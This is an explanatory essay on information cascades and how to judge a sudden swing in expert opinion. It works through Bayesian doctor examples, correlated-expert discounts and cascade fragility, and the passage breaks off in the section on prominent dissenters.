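# Why information cascades collapse, and how to judge a sudden swing in expert opinion

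## What an information cascade is

When experts who agreed on one answer last year agree on the opposite answer this year, an outsider has to work out whether they learned something or followed each other. Counting how many agree won't settle this, because the value of their agreement depends on how many examined the evidence themselves. A thousand specialists who each did so and reached the same conclusion provide strong support for it. But if only three examined the evidence and the other 997 copied them, the agreement is worth roughly as much as three opinions, and a small surprise might change the minds of all thousand.

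An *information cascade* is a run of people whose best choice, given what earlier people did, no longer depends on their own information. In economists' model of cascades, sensible people copy others because they have weighed everything they can see and copying is the best choice, not because they are lazy or afraid of standing out.

Two papers published in 1992 independently described information cascades. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, opens with a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, an example he credits to an anonymous referee. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has one private hint, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's hint from that choice.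 Her own hint for B cancels it, which leaves her with only the 51 percent, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could pool the hints would be practically certain that B is better.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) use an example closer to expert opinion, the submission of their own paper to a journal. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper should lean towards rejection, since the first referee may well have seen something wrong with it. If the second referee also rejects it, a third who hears of both rejections has even more reason to reject it, whatever he thinks of the paper himself.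 One question they address is whether a good paper can become unpublishable in this way.

### The simple binary model

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research on the subject, starts with a simplified case called the simple binary model. The world is in one of two states, each person takes one of two actions, and everyone wants their action to fit the state.

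Suppose that a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and that doctors decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each doctor has one *private signal*, a piece of evidence that only she can see, such as how her own few patients did on the treatment. The signal is either encouraging or discouraging, and it is correct with probability p, called its *precision*, which is 0.7 here. The signals are independent given the truth about the treatment, meaning that one doctor's luck with her patients has no bearing on another's. Every doctor sees what all the earlier ones chose, and in what order, but not their signals. A doctor who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

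Odds make it easiest to follow what each doctor should conclude. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. An encouraging signal turns up 70 percent of the time if the treatment is better and 30 percent of the time if it is worse, so its likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A doctor who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and gets an encouraging signal moves to 7 to 3, a probability of 70 percent that the treatment is better. A discouraging signal has a ratio of 3/7, so one signal of each kind multiplies to 1 and leaves her odds unchanged.

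### The first four people

Ann goes first. She has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is encouraging and rejects if it is discouraging. Everyone after her can therefore infer her signal from her choice. Suppose she adopts.

Bob therefore starts with odds of 7 to 3. If his own signal is encouraging, he adopts. If it is discouraging, it cancels Ann's, the odds return to 1 to 1, and he tosses the coin.

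If Bob adopts too, Carol cannot tell whether he had an encouraging signal or adopted on a coin toss, so his choice is weaker evidence than Ann's. If the treatment is better, Bob had a 70 percent chance of an encouraging signal, plus half of the remaining 30 percent from the coin, so his chance of adopting was 85 percent. If the treatment is worse, his chance was 30 percent plus half of 70, or 65 percent. The likelihood ratio of his adopting is 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3. Multiplying this by Ann's 7/3 gives Carol odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the treatment before she consults her own patients. If they did badly, her signal multiplies the odds by 3/7 and brings them down to about 1.3 to 1, which still favours the treatment. Carol is in a cascade because she adopts whichever signal she has.

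Dan sees three adoptions. He knows that Carol would have adopted regardless, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he learns nothing from it. He therefore faces the same decision she did, and so does everyone after him.

| Doctor | Earlier choices | Odds before own signal | Odds after a discouraging signal | Choice on a discouraging signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | none | 1 to 1 | 3 to 7 | rejects |
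| Bob | 1 adoption | 7 to 3 | 1 to 1 | tosses a coin |
| Carol | 2 adoptions | about 3 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 | adopts |
| Dan | 3 adoptions | about 3 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 | adopts |

The *public belief* is the probability that an outsider would assign after seeing everyone's actions but no private signals. It does not change after Bob's action, no matter how many doctors follow.

If Bob had rejected after Ann adopted, his choice would have revealed a discouraging signal, because he would never reject with an encouraging one. His signal would have cancelled Ann's, so Carol would have chosen as if she were first, and Dan would have been in Bob's position. In general, only the lead matters, and a cascade begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead of the other.

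Cascades tend to start quickly. When the treatment is better, the formulas that Bikhchandani and colleagues derived in 1992 give a 59.5 percent chance, at this precision, that Ann and Bob start a cascade of adoption. There is a 19.5 percent chance that they start a mistaken cascade of rejection, and a 21 percent chance that Carol can still use her own signal. Each further pair of doctors has the same 21 percent chance of cancelling out, so the chance that ten doctors pass without a cascade is about four in ten thousand.

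The order of the signals can determine what every doctor chooses. If the first two doctors get encouraging signals and the next two get discouraging ones, everyone adopts. If the same four signals arrive in the reverse order, everyone rejects. This would not happen if the doctors could see each other's signals. Later doctors would then know about Carol's bad results even if she adopted, along with the results of everyone after her, and late doctors would almost always choose correctly. Each doctor does the best she can for her own patients, but when she follows the others, her choice does not reveal her own signal to those who come after her. Banerjee named this effect the "herd externality". He showed that people who did not yet know their place in the order might all agree to stop the first few from watching one another.

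Experts don't only act but also publish data and argue, and to the extent that they do, their signals stop being private. Bikhchandani and colleagues answer that actions may be more credible than words, which seems fair for a doctor's prescriptions but less so for a published trial. The model also depends on coarse choices. If each doctor had to announce an exact probability, Ann would say 70 percent or 30 percent depending on her signal, Bob's figure would reveal his signal too, and no cascade could form.

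Adding one more option does not always help, though. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues add a halfway choice between adopting and rejecting, and penalise each person by the square of her distance from the truth. With p at 0.7, the first person takes the halfway choice whichever signal she gets, because it limits her penalty, and everybody copies her. A profession that can answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure" could presumably get stuck on "unsure" in much the same way.

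### Cascades and herds

A *herd* is a run of people who all make the same choice, for whatever reason. Herds and cascades can each occur without the other, but they occur together in the simple binary model, which makes them easy to confuse. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Banerjee wrote of "herd behavior" where most later authors write of cascades.

Herds often form without a cascade. Drivers in a country all keep to the same side of the road because it is dangerous not to, and they don't infer from each other that one side is better. Other causes of herding that Bikhchandani and colleagues list are punishment of deviants, a preference for conformity, and open communication, in which early adopters explain the benefits to later ones. Doctors who could see all of each other's signals would also herd, because they would all have the same evidence.

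Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that when there is no upper limit to how strong a private signal can be, cascades might never arise even though herds must. Suppose the public odds have reached 20 to 1 in favour of a treatment, but a few doctors hold evidence strong enough to divide those odds by 50. Those doctors would still reject the treatment. So when the next doctor adopts it, she is still using her own signal, because she would have rejected it if she held such evidence. Others learn a little from her choice, and a little less from the next doctor's. A group like this eventually settles on the right answer, though it can take a very long time.

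A cascade can also occur without a herd, and it needs only one person. For example, if each firm that enters a market makes entry less profitable, then after enough firms have entered, the next should stay out whatever its own research suggests. That firm ignores its own signal and does the opposite of its predecessors. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a cascade is defined by ignoring one's own signal and does not require a long string of identical choices.

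A record of who chose what therefore cannot by itself establish that a cascade is under way. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) had to elicit participants' beliefs as well as observe their choices to distinguish cascades from herd behavior. For a consensus of experts, the corresponding question is whether a typical member would have taken the other side if her own evidence had pointed there. If so, the members are still using what they know, and each additional member adds information. Otherwise, the size of the consensus is only weak evidence for its conclusion.

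### Three other sources of a sudden swing

A modest piece of public evidence can break a cascade, so a sudden swing in opinion may be a cascade collapsing. But people who were never in a cascade can also change sides quickly and together.

The simplest reason for a sudden swing in expert opinion is new evidence that everyone sees, such as a large trial or an official finding on the hazards of smoking. If the evidence is strong enough, experts who reasoned independently will all rightly change their minds in the same month.

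Private information that has built up unseen can also be released all at once, which the literature calls an *informational avalanche*. Lee (1998), in *Market Crashes and Informational Avalanches*, modelled a securities market in which trading costs keep many traders from acting on what they know. In the model, a small trigger eventually reveals the accumulated information, and prices move sharply with no matching news.

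Finally, speaking honestly may become less risky. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a study of why revolutions surprise even their leaders, uses the term *preference falsification* for expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. People can misrepresent their beliefs in the same way when honesty is penalized. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of betraying their own view. The rewards for joining either side grow with that side's apparent support, so a slight rise in visible opposition can bring out a few more dissenters, who in turn bring out others. Public opinion then reverses, although hardly anyone's private view has changed.

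Experimental evidence suggests that the social penalty for candour can fall this quickly. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and eventual victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views publicly. They reported in their 2017 working paper that participants at first behaved differently when they expected a surveyor to see their decision, but that this difference disappeared once they thought Trump was more popular. There would have been no such difference in a cascade, where people copy others because they think those others know something, and so believe what they say.

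## Estimating how much evidence a consensus holds

In the doctors' cascade, nobody after Bob acts on her own signal, so the public belief stays at odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the treatment. The strength of such a consensus as evidence depends on how often a cascade settles on the right answer, which can be calculated exactly for the simple binary model.

### How often a cascade is right

Suppose the treatment really is better, and take the doctors two at a time. Ann and Bob start a correct cascade if both adopt. Ann adopts with probability p. Bob then adopts if his signal is encouraging, or if it is discouraging and the coin comes up for adoption, which makes p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. The chance that both adopt is therefore p(1 + p)/2. With probability p(1 − p) they make opposite choices, and Carol and Dan start again with the same chances that Ann and Bob had. Adding the first pair's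 chance of starting a correct cascade to the second pair's, the third pair's and so on gives a geometric series, and its sum is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At a precision of 0.7 this comes to 1.19/1.58, or 75 percent. At 0.6 it is 0.96/1.52, or 63 percent. The 75 percent figure is also the public belief inside a cascade of adoption, where the odds are 3 to 1. So an outsider who sees a thousand doctors adopt the treatment, and knows how they came to do it, should be 75 percent sure that it is better, compared with the 70 percent accuracy of one doctor judging independently.

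Pooling the private signals would be far more accurate. Someone who saw a hundred of them and sided with the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time at a precision of 0.6, and more than 99.99 percent of the time at 0.7. Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the loss by how much of the gap between one person's accuracy and perfect accuracy the cascade closes. It closes about 8 percent of the gap at 0.6, about 18 percent at 0.7, and less than half at any precision.

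A cascade's outcome can depend on the order of the signals, which economists call path dependence. As a result, a whole profession can act against its own combined evidence. Suppose ten doctors hold four encouraging signals and six discouraging ones. The four encouraging signals cancel four of the discouraging ones, and the remaining two put the odds that the treatment is better at 9 to 49, or about 16 percent. But if Ann and Bob, who choose first, hold two of the encouraging signals, all ten doctors adopt it anyway. Early choices seem to have mattered similarly in an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, which Bikhchandani and colleagues cite. Visitors to an online music market could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. When the experimenters ran several such markets separately, a song's popularity in one was only weakly related to its popularity in another.

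### Counting independent opinions

Nobody knows p for a real profession, and experts do not form their opinions one at a time in a fixed order. A rougher estimate is still possible and worth working out on paper, because people seem not to correct for overlapping information unaided. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three studies in which decision makers' confidence rose with the agreement among their advisers but did not respond to how much the advisers' underlying information overlapped.

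A reader starts the estimate by listing the people who make up the consensus and noting whether each one examined the evidence or adopted someone else's view, and whose. The reader then removes anyone who only adopted a colleague's view.

Many people will have partly followed others and partly judged for themselves. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett suggests asking how well one could have predicted the follower's opinion from the leader's. He imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five logic questions in six correctly. If Chad always copies Beth, their agreement leaves an outsider 83 percent sure of the answer, the same as Beth's answer alone would. If they work independently, it leaves the outsider 96 percent sure. If Chad copies but has an even chance of catching and correcting a mistake, the figure is 91 percent. So if a colleague's argument changed an expert's mind, it matters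 whether a bad argument would have persuaded her too.

Even after excluding people who copied others, a count of opinions can overstate the evidence, because people who have never met can make the same mistakes. Barnett gives the example of millions of people who all judge the sex of a chicken by the same rule, which is right 90 percent of the time. If none of them ever misapplies it, their unanimous verdict provides no more evidence than one person's. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled the agreement between judges mathematically and found that a central factor was how closely related the judges' cues were.

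For this kind of overlap there is a standard discount from survey statistics. If n experts hold opinions whose errors have an average correlation of r, they count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the short derivation. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance v, has variance v/n, because individual errors tend to cancel. If every pair of errors has correlation r, they cancel less well, and the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally reliable.

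Thirty experts with r at 0.5 count as about two independent experts (30/15.5). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is two here.

| Correlation r | 10 experts | 30 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out these limits for experts estimating an unknown quantity and called them "remarkably low".

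The r in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors, which can't be reliably judged from how often they agree. Beth and Chad will give the same answer at least two times in three merely because both are usually right. Estimating r requires checking how often they were both wrong on the same question, using questions whose answers are now known. If two experts each got six out of 36 such questions wrong, independent errors would coincide on about one question, which makes r zero. If they shared all six errors, r would be 1, and if they shared three, it would be 0.4.

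Language models leave a tidier record of their judgements than most professions do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The evidence on people is less exact but points the same way. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, analysed every study in a large database at TU Delft, a Dutch university. Where the experts' judgements were correlated, methods that allowed for the correlation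 produced better forecasts.

When the record is thin, it is better not to estimate a separate r for each pair of experts, since those estimates introduce error. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* recommends one common value for every pair. An outsider with no record can try several values. For thirty experts, any r between 0.2 and 0.5 makes the consensus equivalent to about two to four and a half independent experts, which is often precise enough.

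The formula cannot replace the list, though. If twenty of the thirty experts copied a twenty-first and the other nine made up their own minds, slightly under half of all pairs are perfectly correlated and the rest are uncorrelated. The average r is then 0.48, and the formula gives two independent opinions. But someone who knows who copied whom can remove the twenty copyists and still have ten. The majority of those ten may even disagree with the majority of the thirty. If eight of the nine independent experts dissent, the head count is 22 to 8 in favour, but the independent opinions are 8 to 2 against. The formula estimates how much evidence a head count holds when every expert is treated alike, so it should be applied only after the copyists are removed, to allow for whatever the remaining experts have in common.

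### When a consensus holds more than the model suggests

The 75 percent ceiling can disappear if experts publish their reasons and data. A reader who has a hundred doctors' patient records can pool them herself and ignore what each doctor adopted. People who cannot judge the data can fall back on counting opinions.

Stated probabilities also help if the scale is fine enough. In the previous section's variant, everybody copies a halfway choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, when signals have a precision of 0.7, increasing the number of evenly spaced options from three to five cuts the typical error of the eventual consensus from 0.5 to less than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. When signals are very weak, with a precision of 0.51, even 49 options do no better than three.

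One cannot simply add up stated probabilities, however, because later speakers have already taken account of earlier ones. Eyster and Rabin (2012), in *The Limits to Imitation in Rational Observational Learning*, imagine three people who simultaneously put a claim at 90 percent, or 9 to 1. Three more, who have heard them, also say 90 percent. The first three signals together are worth 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, so a listener with no information of his own should have been almost certain that the claim was true. To end up at only 9 to 1, each of the later three must hold a private signal of 81 to 1 against the claim, and all six signals combined make it 729 to 1 that the claim is false. This assumes that everyone reasons perfectly from independent signals. Real experts who say 90 percent after hearing their colleagues say it are probably just agreeing with them, so the example is more useful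 as a warning against adding up opinions than as a method for estimating the evidence behind them.

A consensus is also stronger if some members are likely to hold very strong evidence, since they would have dissented if that evidence had contradicted it. It is hard to say how much stronger. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that no data can show whether such evidence is extremely rare or nonexistent. They add that if private information takes even a little money or effort to acquire, people eventually stop acquiring it. For example, a specialist has little reason to spend a month checking a claim that is probably true.

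Stubborn people also raise the limit on how much evidence a consensus can hold. If Bob overrates his own patients' results and acts on them when he should have tossed a coin, and the other doctors know this, they can infer his results from his choice. The chance of a correct cascade then rises from 75 to 81 percent.

### Mistaking shared evidence for copying

The worst error is to treat the effective number as a measure of how strong the evidence is. Suppose thirty cardiologists read the same large trial and all change their minds. If the trial is wrong, they will all be wrong together, so r is close to 1 and the formula reduces them to about one opinion. That is correct in the sense that they share one piece of evidence. But a good trial might have a likelihood ratio of 100, while one doctor's private signal in the earlier example had a ratio of 7/3. Thirty people who read the trial get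 the same effective number as thirty who copied a colleague with a few patients, but the agreement of those who read the trial deserves far more weight.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give an example in which a weather forecast is right 80 percent of the time and two friends, Alex and Jessie, pass on what they heard, not quite reliably. Alex's report of a coming storm raises a listener's belief from 50 to 68 percent. If Jessie heard a separate forecast, her agreement raises it to 82 percent. If she heard the same forecast, her agreement raises it to 76 percent, because it helps confirm what the forecast was. If she had only repeated Alex, belief would have stayed at 68 percent. With enough friends who heard the same forecast, belief would level off at 80 percent, the accuracy of the forecast itself. Similarly, the confidence that agreement among experts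 who share evidence can justify is limited by the quality of that evidence, which may be very high.

This situation is probably common. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it holds in every courtroom and in many expert panels. Correlation between experts' opinions will not reveal it because, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, shared evidence, conferring and similar training can all produce the same pattern of agreement. One has to ask the experts what they read. Even then, one cannot calculate exactly how much evidence a real profession's consensus holds. Pilditch and colleagues show that the usual Bayesian methods cannot determine how far to discount a report once it has passed through a third person who combined several reports.

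A group with a higher effective number of independent judges is not necessarily more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of language models on 400 questions with known answers. Three strong models from different companies made such similar errors that they counted as only 1.4 independent judges, and their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. A panel of eleven strong and weaker models counted as 3.8 judges, and its majority was right 91.5 percent of the time. Three specialists with the same training may likewise be a better guide than a dozen amateurs with varied backgrounds.

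## Estimating how small a shock can reverse it

A consensus based on little evidence should take little evidence to overturn. A cascade *breaks* when people in it start using their own signals again. If a new cascade then forms on the opposite choice, that is a *reversal*. A cascade is *fragile* if one more public signal, no better than a single person's private signal, could break it.

### Why a long cascade is no sturdier than a new one

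After Ann and Bob have adopted the treatment and a thousand doctors have copied them, the public odds in its favour are still 3.05 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that contrary news only has to offset the last choice that conveyed any information, even if millions of people have imitated it since.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give a general limit, the Two-Signal Principle, in a later version of their survey. Once the public evidence outweighs the strongest signal one person can hold, the next person copies and adds nothing to that evidence. The public evidence therefore never reaches the strength of two such signals. At a precision of 0.7, two signals would give odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, and the evidence in the doctors' cascade stays well below that. The limit disappears if private signals can be arbitrarily strong.

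In other theories of conformity, a small shock has a large effect only if a society happens to be near a tipping point. Cascades always end up near one, because people start copying as soon as the public evidence slightly outweighs a single private signal. But this assumes that everyone realises how little evidence the later adoptions add. A doctor who mistakes them for a thousand independent judgements will not change her mind over one discouraging study.

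### From one disclosure to a reversal

Suppose a health agency publishes a discouraging study that is exactly as reliable as one doctor's private signal. It multiplies the odds by 3/7, cutting them from 3.05:1 to 1.31:1. If the next doctor, Eve, has an encouraging signal, her odds return to 3.05:1 and she adopts. If her signal is discouraging, they fall to 0.56:1 and she rejects. She follows her own signal either way, so the cascade has broken.

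| Public odds | If the next doctor adopts | If the next doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 to 1 | odds rise to 3.05 to 1 and the old cascade resumes | odds fall to 0.56 to 1 |
| 0.56 to 1 | odds return to 1.31 to 1 | odds fall to 0.24 to 1 and a cascade of rejection starts |

A reversal therefore takes two rejections in a row. If Eve rejects and the doctor after her adopts, the odds return to 1.31 to 1 and the process starts again.

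If the treatment is worse, so that the herd was wrong, each doctor has a 70 percent chance of a discouraging signal. The probability of two in a row is 0.49, and the probability of a rejection followed by an adoption is 0.21. Adding up the chances of a reversal on the first attempt, the second and so on gives 0.49/(1 − 0.21), or 62 percent. If the treatment is better, the probability of two discouraging signals in a row is 0.09, and the chance of a reversal is 0.09/0.79, or 11 percent.

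An outsider does not know whether the herd was right. After the study, odds of 1.31 to 1 mean a 57 percent chance that it was right and a 43 percent chance that it was wrong. Weighting 11 and 62 percent by these chances gives an overall figure of 33 percent. This figure is exactly one third at any signal precision, provided that the study is as reliable as a private signal.

So even in the model, the doctors go back to adopting after two-thirds of breaks. When they reverse instead, the final odds of 0.24 to 1 give the new consensus an 81 percent chance of being right, compared with 75 percent for the original cascade.

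An even weaker study could still break the cascade. Eve's signal begins to matter once the public odds fall below 7 to 3, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.31 against the treatment. A study that is right 57 percent of the time meets that requirement.

An encouraging study would instead have raised the odds to 7.1 to 1, and it would then have taken two discouraging studies to break the cascade. Public evidence accumulates, unlike copied choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much this helps when private and public signals both have a precision of 0.75. With no public signals, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86 percent, and ten raise it to 98 percent.

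Their candidate for a real reversal is a village in New Mexico where 84 growers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent within two years, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This may have been a mistaken cascade that broke, or the growers, who had eaten the corn by then, may simply have learned from the results. The simple binary model doesn't allow for such learning, because each person chooses only once. *The Stability of Information Cascades* (Mewis, 1998) extends the model to people who keep receiving signals after they switch and can switch back.

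### When the truth may have changed

A cascade can also break without any new evidence if people suspect that the facts have changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with private signals that are right 90 percent of the time. After a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10 percent chance that a coin toss decides again which option is better, and so a 5 percent chance that the better option has changed. The 101st person knows these odds but not whether the change happened.

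Just before that point, a cascade has a 94 percent chance of being right, or odds of 15.5 to 1. One contrary signal divides the odds by 9 and leaves them at 1.7 to 1, so everyone still copies. The possibility that the truth has changed lowers the 94 percent to just under 90, or 8.6 to 1. A contrary signal now brings the odds to 0.95 to 1, so the 101st person follows her own signal. If she and the next person both get contrary signals, the cascade reverses. The chance of that is 9.35 percent, nearly twice the chance that the truth has changed. Including reversals that take longer raises it to 10.3 percent.

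Bikhchandani and colleagues call these swings fads, a name that makes them sound worse than they are. About half of the reversals in the example correct a cascade that was wrong from the start. Another four in ten follow a real change in which option is better, and only one in ten abandons the right choice.

The result also depends on how precise the signals are. At a precision of 0.9, the chance of a change must exceed 4.5 percent to break the cascade, so 5 percent is only just enough. At 0.7, a 5 percent chance would leave the doctors' odds at 2.7 to 1. A discouraging signal would lower them only to 1.15 to 1, so everybody would go on adopting. The chance of a change would have to exceed 10.5 percent to break that cascade.

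But small doubts can add up. Suppose that before each new doctor chooses, there is a 1 percent chance that the better treatment becomes the worse one. The public belief then drifts from 75 percent towards 50. After about a dozen doctors it falls below 70, and the next doctor uses her own signal. *The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World* (2022) shows that every cascade in such a world has a maximum length, which depends on the precision of the signals and the probability of change.

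*Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022) concludes that a society stays responsive only if its members regularly act on fresh information, which limits how much they can rely on each other, however small the probability of change. Even then, the consensus lags when the truth changes. An old consensus about a fast-moving subject therefore deserves less weight than an equally old one about a settled subject, unless the people who hold it have kept checking.

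### People who act on their own signals

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that laboratory cascades tend to collapse soon after they form. One reason may be that some people follow their own evidence when, according to the model, they should copy others. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) worked out how many of these people, whom they call revealers, a group needs to correct its mistakes. In their model, everyone else reasons perfectly and knows how common revealers are, but not who they are.

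Suppose that 1 percent of doctors are revealers and that the rest are in a cascade of adoption. If the treatment is better, 30 percent of the revealers get discouraging signals, so about three doctors in every thousand reject it. If it is worse, about seven in a thousand do. Later doctors can count the rejections and gradually work out whether the treatment is better or worse.

In that case, the length of a cascade matters. With 1 percent revealers, a thousand more adoptions with no rejections would multiply the odds in favour of the treatment by about 56. So a lack of dissent can be good evidence, but only if some people would have dissented and others would have noticed.

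But each revealer ignores what everyone else has learned and is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the share of revealers in the group never falls, neither does the rate of these errors. If revealers become rare too quickly, a mistaken cascade may continue after the last one. Peres and colleagues proved that the best compromise is to make a person's chance of being a revealer inversely proportional to their place in line, so that the thousandth person is half as likely to be one as the five-hundredth. The chance of a wrong choice then falls at the same rate, and no other schedule can make errors disappear faster in the long run.

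For a precision of 0.7, their formulas imply that roughly the first two dozen people should all use their own signals, and that each later person, in place t, should do so with probability about 24/t. About 110 of the first thousand people would then be revealers, but only about 280 of the first million. The thousandth person would be wrong about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in a group without revealers. These figures are rough because the theorem describes very long lines.

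The number of revealers needed grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 55 revealers in this case. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) proves that the number of people who choose wrongly also grows at least logarithmically, even in the best possible network of who sees whose choices.

Slight stubbornness does not eliminate wrong cascades. In an earlier model by Bernardo and Welch, which Peres and colleagues discuss, a lasting chance of a wrong cascade remains even with people who overrate their own signals, unless they disregard others entirely.

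Occasional re-examination can also break a cascade. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) models people who may misread the record of earlier choices, some of whom make the effort to learn to read it correctly. If each person has at least a 2 percent chance of learning this, and then at least an even chance of going against a mistaken cascade, the cascade will break after at most 100 people on average.

### How an early disclosure can leave a group worse informed

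Once a cascade has started, more public information can only help, because people's choices are no longer revealing private information that it could drown out. But it can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen. Suppose the health agency publishes a study that is right 71 percent of the time before Ann decides. Her own signal is right only 70 percent of the time, so she follows the study whatever her patients' results were. Everyone else does the same, so they are all right 71 percent of the time. Without the study, the doctors would have ended up in a correct cascade 75 percent of the time. Ann and Bob gain slightly from the study, but everyone from Carol on is worse off.

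Had the agency waited until the doctors were in a cascade, the same study would have raised their eventual accuracy to about 84 percent.

A slightly less reliable study, right 69 percent of the time, would also have been better, because Ann would still have used her own signal and the eventual accuracy would have been 80 percent. A study that is right 95 percent of the time does more good than the private signals it replaces. In this model, early studies do harm when they are reliable enough to make people ignore their private signals but less reliable than the cascade that would have formed without them.

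When private signals can take more than two values, even a nearly uninformative public disclosure can do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which signals can be low, middling or high, and the first person rejects only if his is low. If he also sees an unfavourable public hint that is right just 51 percent of the time, he rejects on a middling signal too, so his rejection no longer reveals a low one. The second person also sees the hint, but she loses more from his less informative choice than she gains from the hint, and her expected profit falls by about a quarter.

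Public health authorities must therefore weigh when to release sketchy findings. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A new study contradicted those reports and ended the fad, and a later one suggested that oat bran was moderately effective. But the model does not justify secrecy in general, because it assumes that doctors see only each other's choices. The problem would not arise if the authorities could publish the doctors' patient results along with their own study.

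### What makes a consensus sturdy

A penalty for deviating can sustain a consensus when the evidence for it is too weak to do so. Eve, who has seen the discouraging study and has a discouraging signal of her own, puts the chance that the treatment is better at 36 percent. Suppose that choosing the better option is worth 1 to her and the worse one nothing, but that her colleagues impose a penalty of 0.3 on anyone who rejects the treatment. Adopting is then worth 0.36 to her on average, and rejecting is worth 0.64 minus 0.3, or 0.34, so she adopts. She would also have adopted with an encouraging signal, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal, and the consensus survives even though the probability that the treatment is better, based on public evidence alone, has dropped to 57 percent.

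The benefits of matching others' choices have a similar effect. If hospitals share equipment and training for the treatment, each new adopter makes it harder to be the exception. The thousand doctors who followed Ann and Bob then make the consensus much harder to reverse, even though they added no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity based on penalties or shared benefits becomes more robust the longer it lasts, whereas a cascade does not.

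This kind of sturdiness can make a consensus less trustworthy. *Moral Inversion* (2026) models people who get some satisfaction or approval from endorsing a favoured account, whether or not it is true. In its benchmark case, a consensus on that account becomes less reliable as the reward grows, because people endorse it on weaker evidence.

A consensus based on pooled evidence is sturdy for a better reason. If ten doctors share their patients' results and find eight encouraging signals and two discouraging ones, the odds in favour of the treatment are about 161 to 1. One discouraging study cuts the odds to 69 to 1 and changes nobody's choice. A doctor's own signal could affect her choice only after five such studies. It would take far more evidence to change these ten doctors' minds than to change the minds of the thousand who followed Ann and Bob.

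A consensus that has withstood several pieces of contrary news is therefore unlikely to be a fragile cascade. It may still be wrong, and an outsider has to find out whether its members kept their view because they had pooled strong evidence or because they had too much to lose by changing it.

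## Weighing a prominent dissenter or convert

A prominent expert's change of mind can break a cascade, just as a new study can. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, began to warn about its dangers in 2023, and other people had to decide how much weight to give their change of mind. The right weight depends on what the convert knows that others don't, and on what else might have led them to speak.

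### Why it matters when the best-informed person speaks

A *fashion leader* is a person whom others believe to be better informed and so copy at once. Her advantage can be tiny. Suppose Ann chooses first and her signal has a precision of 0.71, everyone else's has 0.7, and all the doctors know this. If Ann adopts the treatment, the odds in its favour are 2.45 to 1. Bob chooses next, and a discouraging signal from his own patients lowers his odds only to 1.05 to 1, so he adopts it regardless, as does everyone after him. The whole profession then acts on Ann's signal alone and is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if her signal were no better than the others'. The effect is the same as if a study with a precision of 0.71 had come out before anyone chose.

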